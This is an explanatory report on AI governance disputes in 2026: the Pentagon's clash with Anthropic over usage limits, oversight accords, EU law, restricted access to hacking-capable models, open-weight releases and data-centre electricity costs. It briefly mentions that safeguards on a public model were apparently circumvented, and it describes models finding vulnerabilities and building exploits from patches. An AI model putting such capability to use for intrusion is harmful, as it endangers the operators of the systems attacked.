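Trump and Hegseth made their case in insults, but it contains a serious argument. Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and can vote them out, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer with a few minutes to stop an incoming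 attack should not have to call a software company first. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, but the procedure Michael described would have given the company a say whenever the Pentagon needed an exception.

Anthropic accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It had two different kinds of reasons for refusing. The first was that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. This is a claim about a product, and Anthropic has some standing to make it because it built and tested Claude.

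The second reason was that the law lags behind the technology. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records from a data broker, collects public posts and obtains footage from street cameras. Until recently, it would have needed thousands of analysts to turn this material into a file on every citizen. That shortage of labour protected people's privacy as much as any statute did. AI agents can now do much of this work, so the protection has disappeared without any change in the law.

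"Lawful" is a loose limit for weapons too. The main US rule written specifically for autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which says that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other law still applies, including the laws of war, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the limits, and Anthropic gained little in the short run by insisting on them. The two sides were really arguing about who would decide whether Claude could be used for these purposes if the Pentagon changed its mind.

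One way to judge their arguments is to suppose that each side in turn is wrong, and see who could put it right.

If the Pentagon is wrong, it might run a surveillance programme that is lawful but that most Americans would reject. The programme would be secret, so the people under surveillance would not know to sue. Congress could end it, but only after learning of it, and voters would find out last. Hegseth's argument is right that the democratic process can correct the government, but that correction depends on information the government controls.

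Anthropic's clause would not have done much better. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's two lines. A supplier cannot police how the military uses its product if it cannot tell whether the product helped to choose a target. The clause would have given an official who objected to a programme a provision to cite, and Anthropic a reason to withhold its next model. The Pentagon would eventually have needed that model, because nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, but withholding it would have been a slow way to stop a programme.

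If Anthropic is wrong, its limits might keep a useful defensive weapon out of service, and soldiers might die as a result. But the Pentagon could buy from someone else, as it did within hours, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. A supplier's mistake is easy to correct while several companies sell models of similar quality. It would be much harder to correct if one company were far ahead or if all of them imposed the same limit. A refusal would then amount to a veto held by people whom voters couldn't remove. So the case for letting suppliers refuse gets weaker as the industry becomes more concentrated.

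The designation itself could also be a mistake, which the courts can correct, but they were slow. Lin gave her final ruling exactly six months after Trump's order. By then the phase-out period had ended, and the designation under review by the D.C. Circuit had stayed in force throughout.

A contract between a company and a ministry is still not a good place to decide how far a government may watch its citizens. No one disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, and a supplier's right to turn down work is a weak safeguard at best. Elected officials would write a statute, and it could bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

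### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States has mostly relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose order had banned its products. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed. Despite its name, the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass people. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

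The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, the Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should measure against are settled. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies also set January dates for board reviews.

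All of the accord's commitments are voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but no law. Each company also hires, and presumably pays, its own auditor, which gives an auditor who wants the contract renewed a reason to avoid finding too many problems.

Financial auditing has the same weakness, because listed companies pay the accountants who check their books. This arrangement failed badly at Enron in 2001, and Congress then set up a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can penalise them. The accord's auditors apparently have no such body overseeing them. They may well discover useful information that outsiders would otherwise never learn, but the company decides what to do about their findings and perhaps whether anyone else sees them.

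"Voluntary" may also overstate how free the companies were. The government had just tried to cut one of the six off from federal business over a contract clause. The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, signing early would be a way to influence the eventual rules.

### The European Union's binding law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows what binding law adds and how it can fall short. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies that don't can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

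The first of these duties should have applied from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit were delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, were delayed by twelve months, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, someone whom a screening program unfairly rejects cannot rely on these duties, though older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

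So the American promises, if the companies keep them, will take effect almost a year before the European high-risk duties. The accord covers companies that build the most powerful models, or in Nvidia's case the chips for them, while the high-risk duties cover particular uses of AI by thousands of firms. The accord more closely matches Europe's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

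EU law also lets developers of most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring check their own compliance. But a public authority can demand the paperwork, order changes and impose a fine, and developers cannot opt out. Postponing their duties was a public process that required a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states, whereas the six American companies could let a deadline pass without anyone's approval.

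A law like the EU AI Act would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so national governments decide how those systems may be used.

### What voters and campaign groups did

The government argued against Anthropic that voters can correct elected officials. They had that chance on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

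*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, including votes on data centres. The overall result therefore does not show what voters think of AI. The results for campaign groups are more revealing, because these groups spent money promoting particular positions on AI. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly and those favouring stricter safety rules did well, though part of this may simply reflect which candidates each group backed in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere.

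Campaigns also used AI while they argued about it. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republicans accounted for about 90% of the advertisements. Some were harmless substitutes for stock footage, but one attributed a fabricated monologue to a Senate candidate in Texas.

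Polls give a clearer picture of what people think about AI, though not of what they want done about it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

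Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause in training, higher taxes on data centres, or just fewer chatbots at work. The poll also doesn't show what that person thinks about military surveillance, which hardly featured in the campaign. So elections are an imprecise way to correct a decision about a single contract clause.

From January 2027, the new Congress's committees can subpoena the Pentagon's AI contracts and question officials under oath about how the military uses the models it buys. Congress could also write limits on domestic surveillance into law, so that they no longer depend on which supplier the Pentagon chooses. According to Transformer, the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

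## Claude Mythos and Kimi: who gets access to the strongest models

The Pentagon could do without Claude because other companies sold models of similar quality. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which for a while had no obvious substitute. The model was so good at programming that it was also very good at breaking into computers, so Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access instead of putting it on general sale. Seven months later, anyone with enough hardware could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of comparable hacking ability from the Chinese company Moonshot. Most people get access to AI by paying for it.

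### Project Glasswing

In the weeks before the announcement, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to a program's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Attackers can exploit such flaws until someone repairs them, so Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing them.

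Anthropic picked the first recipients itself, while discussing the model with US officials. It named eleven, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, using the more definite criterion that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

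This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because if a programmer uses Mythos to repair Linux, everyone who runs Linux benefits, even people who will never have access to the model. Software developer Simon Willison's post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) accepted the restriction for much the same reason Anthropic gave, that the industry needed time to prepare. But banks and ministries also run software they wrote for themselves, and Apple has no reason to check it. JPMorganChase could use Mythos on its own systems, but no European bank was on the launch list.

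European officials complained about this. Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that without it banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had the model, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called it "extremely worrying" that Anthropic would not attend a session on Mythos, Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported. Anthropic blamed the short notice. Unlike Germany's central bank, Switzerland's financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access would itself endanger banks, because the model's findings could overwhelm the staff who had to deal with them.

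The White House also acted as a gatekeeper. It opposed Anthropic's plan in late April to admit about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The administration feared misuse and thought that the secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group did not yet exist. Reports also mentioned a shortage of compute, but Anthropic said that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, even though its parent department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

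LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that by May OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its own model. Three weeks later, Anthropic agreed to give Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, the first EU body to get it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). OpenAI's offer may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, though neither company has said so.

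On 12 June the US government overruled Anthropic's choices. It ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the technique expose only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

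Anthropic later restored both models, giving Mythos 5 first to US organisations that the government had approved. A European power company that had upgraded to Mythos 5 that week would have lost it within days because of a letter it had no right to see or contest.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic still offers a public model, Fable, and a restricted one, Mythos. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. They share the same underlying model and price but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Software screens what users ask Fable and passes many requests about hacking or biology to weaker models. Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, but users have to apply for access.

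Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October. Individuals can get only the lowest, Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software. They need a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission. They must supply evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports, and can have up to 75 users. The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

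This is much fairer than the selection in April. The criteria are public, anyone with a paid account can apply, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But Anthropic still decides, and it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A Brazilian grid operator that wants the top tier must also pass a review that the US government takes part in.

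Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Other security firms need separate approval for each product they build on the restricted models, and Anthropic does not yet approve any product that lets customers write their own prompts. It therefore sets the terms on which some of its competitors can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a similar two-tier system at OpenAI. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. If that body also decided who gets access, it would have no product of its own to protect.

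### What heavy use costs

Nobody vets customers for ordinary work, so their access is limited by what they can afford. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They pay more per token for output, the text the model generates, than for input, the text they send it.

AI agents are expensive mainly because they reread so much. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to fix a program. At each step it reads 100,000 tokens of code and notes and writes 1,000. Its final report may be a page long, but it has read 20 million tokens and written 200,000.

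| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | $25 / $125 | $525 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $42 |

The comparison is rough because some models need more steps than others. Discounts also affect the cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a discounted price of $0.20 per million tokens for text that the system has recently read and stored. If that price applied to 19 of the 20 million tokens, the job would cost about $20, excluding any charge for storing the text.

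Even so, running many agents all day is expensive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI presumably spends much less, since it runs its own models at cost, but a university team of ten working the same way would face an annual bill of $5.5 million. Price probably excludes more people than Glasswing does, though less visibly. One consequence, which Marciniak (2026) points to in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, is that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their own systems.

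### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the irreversible release

Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised to publish it in full by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, and Kimi is now an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it.

Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The effect of the removal was small compared with the model's general improvement, as one would expect if much of the skill of breaking into software is skill at understanding it.

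Moonshot had a good reason to remove material from the training data. Anthropic's screening software runs on computers that Anthropic controls, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without such software, so any lasting protection had to be in the model's parameters. Even that is only a partial defence, because whoever downloads the model can train it further on the missing material.

On 8 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi and Mythos performed about equally at breaking into three simulated computer networks, though neither completed the hardest. Kimi is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of just under seven months, from 7 April to 4 November.

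They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of this by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, analyzed fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

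If Kimi turns out to be more dangerous than Moonshot thought, Moonshot can stop selling access, but it cannot get back the copies people have already downloaded or see what they do with them. Anthropic took Mythos 5 away from every customer in a single evening, which no company or government could do with Kimi.

Kimi appeals to many users because no one can cut off their access to it. A bank in Frankfurt that runs it on its own machines does not depend on the goodwill of Anthropic or the US Commerce Department, and does not have to let either see its data. But publishing a model also means that no one can cut off criminals who use it. The case for publication therefore depends a good deal on how soon criminals would have had a similar model anyway.

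### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The basic method is to take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combine results on many kinds of task. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the best closed model of 1 September, a lag of 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

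Epoch AI applied the same idea to hacking alone. Its Capabilities Index puts results from different tests on one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks, and it has a separate version for cybersecurity. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In spring 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag on the general index at four months for the period since January.

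These results do not really conflict. Raschka measured one unusually strong model on one day, Epoch's four months is an average, and Barry's figure covers a narrower skill and predates the release of Kimi's weights. AISI's comparison gives a gap of about five months in hacking, counting from Mythos 5 in June to Kimi's weights in November.

The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. The most likely explanation is that some open-model developers have, deliberately or not, trained on material close to the public questions. The three-month estimate may therefore somewhat understate Kimi's lag. All these figures also exclude unreleased models, which some developers have been using for months.

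### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The strongest models are so expensive to build that a single company might end up with the whole market. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. Water is the usual example, because a second network of pipes would cost as much as the first and deliver no extra water.

AI has some of the same features. Suppose training a leading model costs $5 billion and answering everyone's requests costs another $10 billion, however many firms share the work. One firm could do both for $15 billion, while four firms that each trained their own model would spend $30 billion in total. Marciniak adds that the advantage can grow over time, because more compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more compute.

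The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib disagree in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, and the market so far fits their position better. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, all of which have paid for the supposedly wasteful duplication. Unlike water pipes, which last for decades, a lead in AI lasts for months. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Once a model like Kimi is available for download, a new seller can skip the $5 billion and pay only for the chips to run it.

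Anthropic's pricing also suggests that it expected competition. It charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview and charges $8 for its more capable successor. Without competitors, it would have had less reason to cut its price by two-thirds in seven months.

This is evidence only against a monopoly in models, and four sellers are still few. Marciniak notes that models that appear to compete may all rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier, and Nvidia's position in chips looks much harder to challenge than anyone's position in models. The duplication also needs investors to keep funding it, and OpenAI's trouble raising $20 billion suggests they may not do so forever. Open-weight competition depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to give away models that are very expensive to make. Even a short lead can be enough for some purposes, possibly including seizing political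 power.

Governments usually deal with a natural monopoly by accepting one supplier and regulating its prices. If Goldstein and Salib are right, regulating AI this way would protect the leading company from the competition that has been bringing prices down.

### What a download leaves out

A model that anyone may download is of little use without computers to run it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which have nearly four-fifths of the world's people. People abroad can rent American chips, so these figures show where the machines are, not who benefits from them. But a government can more easily restrict access to machines on its own territory.

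AI use is spread differently from compute. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 14% in the "Global South". The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, while the United States, which has most of the chips, was at 28%. Those estimates are a year old, and they count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who runs agents all day.

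Almost no one can run a model like Kimi at home. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An operator needs at least eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each to load it, and many more to serve a large number of people. The operator also needs reliable electricity, cooling, and engineers to keep the system running and secure.

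Owners of a downloaded model cannot easily make the next one either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code along with the weights. Small models can also be useful on very little hardware. Farmers in East Africa use one that fits on a phone and diagnoses disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

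Hacking is a harder case, because the strongest models matter most there and finding a flaw is only the start of the work. Anthropic told its Glasswing partners in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that models found. A large bank can assign a team to that, but a district hospital with two IT staff could download Kimi, rent the chips to run it, and find several hundred flaws in its systems but have nobody to fix them.

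## Data centres in the United States: who pays for power, water and chips

The chips that run models like Claude and Kimi sit in data centres, buildings full of computers that need electricity and cooling day and night. The owner of a data centre pays for the electricity it uses, but other people's bills can still rise because everyone connected to a power grid shares many of its costs. The best evidence of this comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C. and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois.

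### From a new data centre to a household bill

A grid must be able to meet peak demand, which in PJM usually comes on a hot summer afternoon. Data centres run almost constantly, so nearly all of their demand counts towards that peak. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, mostly because of data centres, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The increase is roughly the output of 27 large nuclear reactors.

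PJM holds capacity auctions to make sure there are enough power stations. Owners offer to have their power stations available during a future year, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted power station in an area gets the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer PJM needs. This payment is separate from the price of the electricity itself.

A small increase in demand can therefore cost a lot. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity and can get them for $50 each, or $5,000 in total. A data centre adds 2 units of demand, and the only remaining power stations charge $100 per unit. All 102 units now cost $100 each, or $10,200 in total. The region pays $5,200 more, of which only $200 is for the extra units.

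The auction for the year from June 2026 had a similar result. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated it without the large new loads in the forecast, which are mainly data centres. Lahvis and colleagues report that including those loads raised revenue by 82.1% but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%.

High prices have so far attracted few of the new power stations they are meant to encourage. The July 2026 auction cost $16.4 billion and secured only 525 megawatts (MW) from new power stations and upgrades, according to PJM (2026). It left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment, and investors' doubts about how much of the forecast demand will appear. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, which is a weak incentive to build a power station that should last for decades.

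PJM then divides the cost among zones according to their share of forecast peak demand, so a zone with 10% of the peak pays for 10% of the capacity (Bruno, 2026, *Overview of RPM Cost Allocation*). Within a zone, PJM charges the companies that supply electricity to customers. In one of Bruno's examples, three suppliers each serve 40 MW of demand and the forecast adds a 20 MW load. Unless the local utility assigns that load to a particular supplier, PJM charges each of the three as if it served 46.7 MW, including any that will never serve the new customer. Suppliers pass the charge on to households and businesses.

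Data centres can also raise the price of electricity, because more expensive power stations have to run, and they often need new high-voltage lines. In *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel objects that Marylanders must pay hundreds of millions of dollars for lines that data centres in Northern Virginia made necessary. The office represents households, so it is not neutral, but this cost to Marylanders is a good example of a negative externality.

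### One household's share

ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, gives the example of a household responsible for 2.51 kilowatts (kW) of demand in the summer's peak hours. In the year from June 2024, capacity cost $28.92 per MW per day. That is about 88 cents per kW per month, so this household's share was $2.21 a month. The same calculation for later years gives:

| Year from June | Auction price per MW per day | Household's monthly share |
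|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.21 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $20.61 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $25.13 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $25.46 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $24.81 |

The household pays $22.60 more a month in 2028 than in 2024, or about $270 more a year, without using more electricity. ComEd's own figure for 2025, $20.94, is close to the one in the table. PJM and the region's governors agreed on a cap that held down the last three prices. Without it, the 2026 price would have been $389, according to the Maryland office.

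The 2024 price was unusually low, which makes the rise look bigger. ComEd puts the increase for its average residential customer at $12 a month when measured from 2022. The Maryland office estimated increases of $10.43 to $20.81 between the 2024 and 2026 rates, depending on the utility.

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the charges from the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, he said, they were responsible for $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. If data centres account for 38% of the example household's charge in 2028, they cost the household about $9.40 a month.

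Much of that money is for data centres that do not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, according to Utility Dive. Some may never open, because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that by November 2026 utilities had cut their forecasts so much that a planned emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of capacity might shrink to 630 MW.

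The research firm SemiAnalysis mostly blames PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to businesses that follow the data-centre boom, but the Maryland office, which has no such customers, also accuses PJM of understating the available supply. Both explanations can be right, because high demand and an undercount of supply can together raise the price. Either lower demand or an accurate count would then reduce it, so analysts can attribute the same dollars to both causes.

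Owners of existing power stations, such as Constellation and Vistra, are "making a killing" from higher capacity prices, according to *CUB Q&A* (2026) by the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group. Utilities like ComEd pass capacity charges on without a markup. PJM notes that customers do not pay the full $16.4 billion at the auction price, because some suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts. For customers of other suppliers, most of the increase goes to the owners of existing power stations.

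### When a large customer lowers bills

Data-centre companies argue that large customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone, and under some conditions they are right. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a new customer who helps pay it can reduce what everyone else owes.

Suppose a network costs $100 million a year and serves a peak of 1,000 MW, or $100,000 per MW. A 200 MW data centre connects and needs $10 million a year of new equipment. The network now costs $110 million for 1,200 MW, and everyone's charge falls to about $91,700 per MW. If the new equipment costs $40 million a year instead, the charge rises to about $116,700. The break-even point is $20 million, because at that price the new customer costs as much per MW as the existing ones. In general, average charges fall only if

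extra cost ÷ extra demand < existing cost ÷ existing demand.

This condition often holds on a grid with spare capacity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. The condition does not hold in PJM's capacity auctions, where a 0.7% increase in capacity came with an 82.1% increase in cost.

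Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that a 2024 study for the state's legislature found that data centres were then paying their full cost of service. But the study also estimated that building enough power stations and lines for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household bill from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility.

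If a utility builds equipment to supply a data centre with 200 megawatts, but the data centre uses only 50 or closes after six years, other customers are left paying for the equipment. Ohio's regulator addressed this in 2025 with a tariff for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area. Large new data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had not been serious about building.

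In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the cost of their data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay for its own substation and electricity, but its demand still raises the auction price that everybody else pays. He proposes that data centres arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

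PJM's plan for the emergency purchase, which it hopes to open to bids in March 2027, would charge the cost of the new capacity to suppliers in areas where large loads are growing, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Those suppliers may also serve households, so state regulators would have to make sure that the suppliers pass the cost on to the data centres.

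PJM also wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November the market monitor and the states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor can measure the problem but cannot correct it, and PJM needs federal approval to change its own rules.

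### Colossus in Memphis

A company that does not want to wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did this in Memphis, Tennessee, outside PJM's territory. In 2024 it turned an empty appliance factory into a data centre called Colossus, and had the first 100,000 chips running within about four months. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the city, did not approve 150 MW for the site until that November. Meanwhile, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, showed 35 turbines, which had a total capacity of about 420 MW and no air permits.

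Generating power on site spares other customers the cost of new power stations, but people nearby breathe the exhaust. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and some formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, a mostly Black community that already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station nearby. This case fits the conclusion of *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) that AI's environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few actors collect the benefits. The paper draws on a literature review and six interviews, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

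The county health department accepted that the turbines were temporary and needed no permit for their first 364 days. The law centre disagreed, and estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a combined limit of 87 tons a year. Per turbine, that limit is about a sixth of the law centre's lower estimate. The difference comes largely from pollution controls, which xAI could have fitted before it switched the turbines on.

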